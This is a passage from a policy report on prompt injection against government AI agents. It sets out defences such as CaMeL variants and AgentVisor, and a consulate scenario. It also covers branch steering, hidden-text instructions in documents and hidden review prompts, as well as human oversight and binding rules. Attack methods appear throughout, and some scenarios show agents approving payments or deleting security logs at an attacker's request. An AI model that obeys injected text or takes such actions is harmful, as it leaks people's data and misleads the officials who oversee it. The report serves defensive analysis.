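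The same thing could happen when one ministry's agent passes work to another's. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution is multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached to the data. It stopped every attack in their tests, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

### Other designs from 2026

Some newer designs try to recover the lost usefulness. RANDORI, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, completed about as many banking tasks with its checks always on as CaMeL did without policies. Its planner can approve a specific use of untrusted data in advance, through an explicit statement that an auditor can find. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included one. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

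*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second LLM to an ordinary agent to check each action before it happens. The checker receives the operator's rules, the user's request, the proposed action and a short record of earlier steps, but not the outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the request, and whether details such as the recipient match. If it rejects the action, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

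AgentVisor cut the attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered task completion by an average of 1.45 percentage points. Tasks took about 40% longer when there was no attack. These figures look much better than CaMeL's, but Ying and colleagues tested it mainly against known, hand-written attacks. AgentVisor also offers no guarantee like CaMeL's, because an LLM makes the final decision and can be wrong.

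CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the planner's whole program before any of it runs. An agency could require, for example, that the program never closes a case before an officer has reviewed it. If the program breaks this rule, the software shows the planner how, and the planner writes a new one.

### A consular agent

A hypothetical consulate uses an agent to read applicants' emails and book their interviews. In the simplest design, one model reads all the emails and has an officer's access to the mailbox, calendar and case files. This model has all three of Meta's properties, so a single hostile email could make it send out other applicants' details or cancel their interviews.

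In a version based on CaMeL, the consulate approves one standing request to find the case number and preferred dates in each new email, book a suitable interview and confirm it. The planner turns this into a program. The reader receives one email at a time and can return only a case number, some dates and a reason from a fixed list. The booking tool can only assign a free slot to a case without one. Conventional software then sends a standard confirmation to the address already on file.

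| What the email contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| A request for an interview in March | The agent books it |
| An instruction to send out the day's list of applicants | Nothing, because the program has no such step |
| An instruction to cancel a rival's interview | Nothing, because the booking tool can't cancel |
| Another applicant's case number | The agent may book an unwanted interview for that person, who gets the confirmation |
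| A false claim of a medical emergency | The agent books an urgent interview if the policy accepts the applicant's word |
| A request to attend with a sister and keep a passport until after a funeral | The email goes to a member of staff |

A policy could stop most unwanted bookings by requiring the sender's address to match the one on file, but it would also block honest applicants who had changed their address.

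Staff could no longer tell the agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox. They would have to answer unusual requests themselves and approve a new program for each new kind of task, such as moving an interview. If the agent's task completion rate fell as much as GPT-5.5's did with CaMeL, staff would have to handle about 134 more of every 1,000 emails, assuming the agent detected its own failures.

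### Correct actions, wrong judgements

Suppose the consulate also asks this system to summarise the visa file with the doctored employer's letter. If the hidden sentence makes the model reading the file omit the earlier refusal, the officer gets a false summary. CaMeL's guarantee still holds, because the program has gained no extra step and no data has leaked.

In Willison's original design, the planner can tell the software to display a summary without seeing it. This protects the planner but not the person who reads the summary. The interpreter can label the summary as untrusted, but nearly every summary of outside material would carry that label, as with Biba's low-water mark.

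A false judgement can also lead to a wrong action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but they could choose among the existing ones. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could send the agent to a hostile website, because the planner had included a step for dealing with real cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues also altered images so that the model reading the screen would give a false answer that a separate checking model was likely to accept.

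They call this *branch steering*. A government agent's plan might send low-risk applications to a fast queue and high-risk ones to an investigator. An applicant who gets the model that reads applications to return "low" reaches the fast queue without giving the agent any instructions.

Three measures would help with summaries and ratings, though there seems to be little direct evidence of how well they work against injection.

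**Fixed fields.** The reader could fill in a form instead of writing prose. A field with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so four yes-or-no fields and one with eight options carry at most seven bits in total, or 128 different answers. That is too few to pass a hidden instruction on to the next model. But a hijacked reader could still change "earlier refusal: yes" to "no", which takes only one bit. The consulate should therefore take that field from its own records, which the applicant can't edit, and use the reader only for facts that exist nowhere else.

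Software could summarise the file once in full and then again with each document left out in turn. If the earlier refusal appears only when the employer's letter is left out, an officer should read the letter. A file of 20 documents would need 21 summaries, and many differences between them would not be signs of an attack, because documents are supposed to affect a summary. An attacker could also put the same hidden sentence in two documents, so that it still works when either one is removed.

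**A source for every claim.** If each sentence links to its source page, an officer can quickly spot invented or altered facts, but the links don't reveal omissions. A form with a compulsory field for earlier refusals would at least show the officer when the tool had reported none.

### Which uses to give up

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends strict limits outside the model but warns that these may not balance security and usefulness on their own. It suggests adding detectors and leaves deployers to weigh the trade-off. A government with a long backlog has reason to resist a design that can't complete a large share of the work, because people would wait longer for decisions.

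But some of the lost tasks were never safe to automate. Garby and colleagues cite the developers of a similar system, who found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, a request to do everything on a web page's to-do list gives control to whoever can edit the page. When Ma and colleagues tested fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on such open-ended requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on two more precise kinds. A ministry might want its system to refuse open-ended requests like these, even though a benchmark would score each refusal as a failure.

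The losses from blind planning are a weaker reason to give up a use, since better models and plans may recover much of the lost work. An agency should use a model for a judgement only if it can check the answer against something the outsider could not have written. The consulate can check a booking against its calendar and an earlier refusal against its own records. It cannot check a rating of an applicant's honesty based only on the applicant's letters, so it should not ask a model for one.

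## Is human approval enough?

When system design can't stop a model from writing a false summary, agencies usually rely on a person to approve the result. British ministers say asylum caseworkers must still read all the evidence, the US State Department promises that a person will review every automated decision, and CISA wants a human in the loop when AI actively controls equipment. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer can see and how people treat advice that is nearly always right.

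### What a reviewer needs

To catch a summary that injected text has skewed, a reviewer needs:

- the original documents, since a summary gives no sign of what it leaves out
- time to compare them with the summary
- enough expertise to notice that something is missing or odd
- authority to refuse, without a penalty for slowing the queue
- a source of information that the attacker has not touched

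The last item matters because originals can mislead too. If an applicant supplied everything in a file, an officer who reads all of it still has only the applicant's account.

Many reviewers lack at least one of these. An official in Washington who reads a briefing based on forty cables doesn't have the foreign statement behind the cables. A British caseworker has the interview transcript, but the summary saves time only if the caseworker reads less of the transcript.

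### How people use automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. A false pressure setting in a work order could lead to the first kind, and a visa summary that leaves out an earlier refusal could lead to the second.

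Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI in a national-security task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

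Reliance on AI advice rose and then fell with experience of AI. People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The figure peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background and dropped to 16% among those with the most. These figures include switches to correct answers, so they measure reliance rather than mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

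A follow-up by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. (The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.) Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it.

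Officials may do worse than either group, because the participants had two advantages. They could check the advice against the picture in the easier rounds, and they gave their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. A caseworker who starts from a summary has no earlier judgement to compare it with. An agency could require caseworkers to form their own judgement first, but they would have to read the file before the summary.

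Experiments with professionals have found larger effects. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Caseworkers without help got 49% right, and those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was at least 96% accurate did 27 percentage points better. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds compared with no suggestion. That last result rests on only four questions, and the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the caseworkers had no second source to check the suggestions against.

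Training does not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases, and that group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower than the other group's. Long experience helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

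Reviewers may also miss consistent bias in an AI's recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, some of which were discriminatory. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The European Commission (2025), whose research centre ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

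*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online workers with little reason to check anything. Officials who are accountable for real cases may therefore be more careful than the worst results suggest. However, the physicians and radiologists were experts too, though their mistakes would not have harmed any patients.

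Officials' opinion of a tool is a poor guide to whether it helps them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. An LLM suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The staff rated it highly, but it improved neither the quality nor the speed of their work compared with a group that had no AI. The evidence for intelligence work is even thinner. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the research, found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions.

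None of these experiments involved an attacker, and none tested summaries of long files. The errors were ordinary mistakes, biases or faults that the researchers had planted. An attacker can choose the error that a reviewer is least likely to notice. Attacks would also be much rarer than the errors in these experiments, which probably makes them harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A better model may therefore improve most decisions while making its reviewers less likely to notice a rare summary that an attacker has changed.

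### Tests with hostile material

The few tests with hostile material suggest that people do well when the attack is in plain view. *VerificAgent* (2025) describes 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in the memory of an agent that operates a computer. Automated filters stopped 47, and human reviewers found and removed the other 13. The reviewers could read the rules directly, and some were blatantly dangerous. Missing none of 13 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 20%.

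*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested human supervision of an AI agent on websites built to manipulate their visitors. Such manipulation is close to prompt injection, though the pages contained no instructions for an AI. Twenty-two people did some tasks alone and watched recordings of an agent doing others, and they could reject its actions. Supervising the agent raised the share who avoided a harmful pre-selected setting from 33% to 80%. When a page disguised relevant information, only 33% of supervisors avoided the trap, compared with 20% of people working alone. Supervisors tended to follow the agent's path and pay less attention to the rest of the page. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

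### Text the reviewer can't see

Hidden text is harder for a reviewer to detect. In the invented visa case, the officer cannot see the instruction in either the summary or the doctored letter, but would still find the earlier refusal by reading the rest of the file.

Experts can submit work that hidden text has altered, as the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, showed in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs.

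This trap was meant to catch careless reviewers, so it doesn't give a failure rate for careful ones. Anyone who rewrote the LLM's text could have escaped detection, and an odd phrase is easier to overlook than a false conclusion. The organisers' tests are more worrying for a visa office, because most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. That is far more often than models obeyed the plain commands to leak secrets described earlier. A model may treat a harmless-looking request about the content of a review as part of the job, and it might do the same with a visa summary.

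Software can find much of this text by comparing what a machine extracts from a document with what a person would see. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool that does so in four steps:

1. It extracts the document's text in small blocks and looks for passages that resemble any of ten phrases typical of injections.
2. It makes a picture of the part of the page where each suspicious passage should appear.
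3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of words into text, on that picture.
4. It reports any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but missing from the picture.

The method works however someone hid the text, including with white lettering, with tiny type, behind an image or beyond the edge of the page. OCR can sometimes read lettering too faint for a person to see, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas first.

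PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray made for the test and in all 113 real ones. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, a rate of 0.092%. At that rate, a million single-document immigration files would produce about 920 false alarms. But Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for well-known injection phrases, several of which are also on the tool's list, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the tool would handle unfamiliar wording. The sentence in the invented visa letter doesn't closely resemble any of the ten phrases on the list and might get through the first step. The tool would also miss most of the hidden keywords in the résumé study, because they contain no instruction.

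PhantomLint doesn't catch visible text, because the extracted text matches the picture. Detectors that look for suspicious wording also struggle with persuasive visible passages. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test on pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause, which was either neutral or a false claim that the email assistant already had permission to act. The detector Prompt Guard 2 would rank a random email with the false claim as more suspicious than a random neutral one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The email alone doesn't show whether the user gave permission.

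A person can read visible text and may know that nobody gave such permission. Software that finds hidden text therefore complements a human reviewer, provided the reviewer opens the original. An agency could also give the model only the text that OCR reads from the page, so the model and the officer work from nearly the same words.

### Responsibility and routine

Human approval has value beyond the attacks it stops. An official who signs a decision can explain it, answer an appeal and face discipline for carelessness. People also notice things that nobody programmed a filter to look for, such as the unusual white space in the Connecticut motion.

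But in an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to fix a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from the AI reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. For example, a link to the right page of a transcript makes checking easier, while a fluent paragraph of reasoning may only make the answer more convincing.

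High volume makes this worse. In the invented example of a million visa files, injected text skewed 500 summaries enough to change the outcome. An officer who approved ten summaries a day would see one about every 200 working days and, if they missed it, might never find out. In GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, warns that staff under pressure can accept plausible summaries, file them and then rely on them.

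Approval can then shift the blame without reducing the risk. If an agency expects an officer to approve a hundred summaries a day and one turns out to be false, the record will show the officer's approval but not the lack of time to check. A researcher named Atito made a similar complaint about the hidden prompts in peer review. In *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, she told The Transmitter that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

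### Every case, a sample or only what can't be undone

We can use the same invented example to compare three ways of spending reviewers' time. Suppose comparing a summary with its originals takes 23 minutes, the time the Home Office's asylum tool saved per case, and 5% of decisions are irreversible. The last column assumes the 500 skewed summaries are spread evenly.

| What reviewers compare with the originals | Files | Staff hours | Skewed summaries examined |
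|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000,000 | 383,000 | 500 |
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 3,800 | 5 |
| Irreversible decisions only | 50,000 | 19,000 | 25 |

Reviewing every case gives the best protection in theory, but it cancels the tool's time savings. An agency that wants to keep those savings will be tempted to let reviewers skim, and they would then spend far fewer than the 383,000 hours and approve cases without reading them carefully.

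A small team with enough time can check a random sample of cases to find out how often summaries are wrong and how often the approving officer noticed. Magesh and colleagues describe an existing model in American unemployment insurance, where state and federal teams audit a random selection of decisions every quarter. Random samples reveal common faults much better than rare attacks. They can't protect individual applicants or stop a particular spy, since a 1% sample would miss the spy's file 99 times out of 100.

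Reserving full review for irreversible decisions focuses effort where mistakes do the most harm. Some commercial agents already do something similar, asking for confirmation only before sensitive steps such as payments. Deciding what counts as irreversible is difficult. An agency can reverse a visa approval, but not after the holder has entered the country and disappeared, and nobody can recall a leaked document. Agencies should use fixed rules to decide this, because a hijacked model could label a dangerous action as routine. Conventional software should also write the approval request and show the actual recipient and attachments, since a hijacked model could describe them falsely.

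These methods work better together. An agency could review irreversible decisions in full and sample the rest. It would still need to know whether its reviewers catch errors. Walter (2023) argues that governments should test human oversight and stop relying on it where it fails to prevent harm. A visa office could do this by adding invented files to officers' queues, some with a summary that omits an earlier refusal. It could then count how many of those flawed files the officers send back.

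## What do governments require today?

Governments have published plenty of advice about prompt injection, but few binding rules mention it. None of the main American, British or European rules clearly requires testing against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it, though such attackers achieved some of the highest success rates in published tests.

### Six agencies' advice on agents

The most detailed official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The directorate wrote it with agencies from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

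The six agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that every agent inherits from its LLM. In their example, a phishing email causes an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware. They sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
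| Design and configuration | The software checks permissions only once, at start-up | A compromised scheduling tool gives an attacker access to customers' accounts |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or obeys an attacker | An agent that installs updates also deletes security logs because an insider asked it to |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A malicious tool sends instructions to one agent, which compromises another |
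| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment |

The agencies discuss prompt injection mainly under behaviour, but the harm it can do depends heavily on privilege, as the procurement scenario shows. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent's normal work, so the organisation is slow to notice.

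The agencies call this a confused deputy. In their example, the attacker starts by compromising a tool, but a supplier who hid instructions in an invoice could exploit the same excessive access.

Their main recommendations are to:

- give each agent only the access its task needs, and check its authority at every request
- limit agents to an approved list of tools
- isolate agents from one another and prevent them from altering logs
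- require human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and never let the agent decide which actions those are
- keep the means to undo what an agent has done
- filter inputs for injected instructions, and red-team the agent both before and after deployment

Most of these controls limit the damage a hijacked agent can do and don't depend on the model resisting the attack. The agencies say input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

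Some of their other advice is less useful against injection. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and to prove its identity before every privileged action. That makes agents harder to impersonate, but a hijacked agent still has valid keys. They also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, but the same text could still fool all of them, even if they were built on different models, as happened with four models in the Friendly Fire test.

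The agencies' most restrictive advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They explain that test results can change with small changes in wording and that current tests only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until tests and standards improve, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They add that dropping a low-value process may be safer than giving it to an agent.

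### What governments are deploying anyway

None of this advice is binding, and some governments plan to use AI well beyond what it recommends. Five weeks after the guidance came out, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs defence and intelligence agencies to make leading models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The NSA, which helped write the cautious guidance, is one of the agencies that must carry out the memorandum.

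The memorandum covers AI in general, so an agency could follow both documents by giving analysts chatbots without tools. But the CIA's deputy director expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade, and intelligence work is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive. Of the agents the State Department plans to use, one that handles help-desk requests may qualify as low-risk, but one that helps diplomats with research and scenario planning probably doesn't. The six agencies don't define "low-risk", so each department can decide for itself what qualifies.

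The guidance also contains some tension. The agencies acknowledge at the start that agents already support critical missions in infrastructure and defence, and later recommend controls for high-stakes actions. They seem to have expected that some organisations would not keep to low-risk tasks.

Human approval may be the first control to fail. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture described keeping a human in the AI loop as "untenable" due to cuts (Will, 2026). If a department has too few staff to review an agent's work, adding an approval step on paper doesn't satisfy the guidance.

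### The rules for American civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money and use technology, sets the main binding rules. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, adds requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects.

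OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact when they serve as such a basis. They include risk assessments of people seeking visas or asylum, safety-critical functions of infrastructure, and translation that directly informs an official decision. For high-impact uses, agencies must:

1. test the AI before deployment
2. assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop it
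3. monitor its performance and security
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer people human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements, and they must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, as long as the agency publishes a summary of the waiver. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer approves them.

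M-25-21 does not mention prompt injection. Its closest reference is to "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI", the last of seven factors that OMB says can create or worsen risk. OMB's example is someone making an AI system misclassify an input. Agencies must base their tests on expected real-world outcomes, which could include attacks, but an agency that tested a visa tool only on files that contained no attacks could argue that it had complied.

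The memo's history may explain why it gives so little attention to attackers. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memo to a decade of advocacy that led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint was mainly meant to protect people from unfair or faulty automated decisions. The memo's requirements for impact assessments and appeals clearly reflect that influence, and they would also help an applicant harmed by planted text.

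The phrase "principal basis" leaves a bigger gap. OMB recognises that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, and says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. But the seven duties apply only if the output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency can therefore argue that they don't apply because its officers read the whole file and the AI summary is just an aid. DHS used similar reasoning when it decided that 46 of its AI uses were not high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office similarly advised that hiring tools which support the evaluation of applicants are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

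But the less time an officer spends on the original documents, the more the decision depends on the summary, regardless of how the agency documents the process.

OMB's companion memo on procurement, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. Agencies must judge early whether a product is likely to have high-impact uses. Where practicable, they should also see it tested in conditions close to those of its intended use. An agency could use such a test to try documents containing injected instructions before it signs a contract.

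M-25-22 doesn't apply to common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as OMB's example of a word processor that uses AI to suggest text and correct grammar. It probably does cover software bought mainly for its AI. An office assistant that searches a user's email and files could be hard to classify if it comes with an ordinary office package. EchoLeak and the later Copilot flaws affected assistants of this kind.

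### Standards and cloud approval

Agencies need technical standards to carry out OMB's requirements on AI risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. NIST is now writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents could, for example, turn the principle of least privilege into specific limits on an agent's tools.

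The overlays for LLM assistants and agents are still proposals. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 proposing five overlays, for LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. When NIST last updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), on 20 October 2026, the only draft there was an outline for predictive AI. Predictive systems produce forecasts or classifications, and most don't follow written instructions, so even a finished overlay for them would do little about prompt injection.

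The project has a new name because a presidential order of 29 September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change has no effect on existing legal definitions for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

Two other NIST efforts address the problem, but neither creates a requirement. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on AI covers indirect prompt injection, and in January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on how to secure agents.

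Agencies mostly get commercial LLMs as cloud services, which generally need approval through the FedRAMP programme. Its security requirements come largely from SP 800-53, a catalogue that NIST wrote for computer systems in general. Approval is good evidence that a provider protects its servers, accounts and stored data, but it provides little evidence about whether a model will follow an instruction in a visa file. That also depends on the documents and tools the agency connects to the model.

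In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nextgov/FCW reported that FedRAMP's director then told vendors that are slow to fix flaws to stay out of government. Fast repairs help with specific flaws, such as those Microsoft fixed in Copilot, but no repair removes the underlying weakness. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former officials and security experts that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar routes into government networks.

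### The exemption for national security

Neither OMB memo covers AI that is part of a national security system. American law defines such a system, broadly, as one that handles classified information or is used for intelligence, military command or weapons. OMB also exempts intelligence agencies from the seven duties for high-impact AI, though it encourages them to follow the same practices. The memos do cover the Pentagon's other systems.

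National security systems have their own rules, which are changing. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum and removed some of that administration's restrictions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains. NSPM-11 also ordered a new AI governance policy by early September 2026, which should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, and baseline security practices and standard test methods by early October. Officials may classify some of this work, so outsiders may never learn how well it deals with prompt injection.

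NSPM-11 doesn't mention prompt injection either, but it requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system on which the armed forces depend. The passage seems to be mainly about suppliers that might withdraw or alter their products. Taken literally, it would also forbid any LLM that an adversary could mislead with planted text, and nobody knows how to build an LLM that meets that standard.

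Congress has been more specific. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on AI security. Under Section 1512, the policy must address prompt injection, among other threats. Another section directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI that contractors supply. These two sections leave the details of testing to the Pentagon, and they don't cover civilian departments or intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA. Other parts of the act contain AI provisions for the intelligence agencies.

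Governments have good reason to keep some national security rules and test results secret, because a published report on how a model fails would help a hostile intelligence service write prompt injections. But secrecy also prevents courts, journalists and independent researchers from finding weak tests. The public rules are therefore strictest for offices that deal mostly with ordinary applicants, while the agencies that face the most capable attackers largely check their own work.

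### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies on a voluntary code, the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the government published in January 2025. The code lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. It calls for developers and operators to test a system's security before release or deployment, and recommends independent testers. The European standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a formal standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a ministry could bind a supplier to it by contract.

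The EU's AI Act is a binding law with fines for many violations. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including tools that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its wording on migration is broader than OMB's, because a tool that assists an official can qualify as high-risk without being a principal basis for the decision.

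Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a visa file would very probably count as such an attempt. The article doesn't say how an agency should test for prompt injection. The act does require adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but that requirement applies to companies such as OpenAI and covers large-scale risks from the model itself, so a model could pass those tests and still perform badly in a visa office's system.

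The act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also lets a provider treat a tool on the high-risk list as lower-risk if the tool only does narrow procedural or preparatory work and doesn't profile people. A provider might claim that a summary only prepares for an official's decision, much as American agencies say their tools only support decisions.

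The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk border and infrastructure systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Many systems that public authorities already use will have until August 2030 to comply.

### How the rules compare

The table leaves out M-25-22, which mainly concerns how agencies buy AI.

| Rule or guidance | Status in late 2026 | Names prompt injection? | Requires adaptive tests? | Covers intelligence and defence? |
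|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Advice | Yes | No, but recommends red-teaming | Yes |
| M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | No | No, but requires tests before deployment | Not national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the main duties |
| NSPM-11 | Binding on national security agencies | No | No, but orders standard test methods | Yes |
| NIST overlays for agents | Not yet drafted | Undecided | Undecided | Not binding on national security systems |
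| FedRAMP | Generally required for federal cloud services | Not in the main control catalogue | Not specifically for LLMs | Not classified systems, and the Pentagon adds its own rules |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1512 | Binding on the Pentagon | Yes | Left to the Pentagon | Defence only |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Yes | No, but call for security testing | No specific exclusion |
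| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 for border and infrastructure uses | No | No | No |

These gaps can overlap. Suppose the invented consulate's tool only summarises visa files and an officer makes every decision. The tool can't take actions, so it isn't an agent and most of the Five Eyes guidance doesn't apply. If the consulate is American, the State Department could decide that the summary is not a principal basis for the decision, in which case the seven duties would not apply. For a British consulate, the code is voluntary.

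An EU country's consulate would have the strongest duty, unless the supplier successfully argued that the tool only does preparatory work. But if the consulate starts using the tool before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the tool's design, it may not have to comply until 2030.

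## What could an assurance regime require?

The existing rules mostly direct agencies to test and monitor AI without specifying what the results have to show. An *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular claim about a system is true, would make that explicit. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written similar documents, called safety cases.

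In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) adapt the method for the Pentagon, where several of them work. In their version, the main claim is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" while it operates within a defined scope. The claim therefore applies to a particular use, since the same model could be acceptable for searching a ministry's own rules but not for summarising strangers' letters. No system is free of risk, so an official also has to state which remaining risks the agency accepts.

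Britain's NCSC builds its assurance cases from claims, arguments and evidence, as it explains in *Making principles based assurance a reality*. It begins with principles that describe an ideal product and breaks each one into smaller claims that are easier to support with evidence.

### A case for an asylum-summary tool

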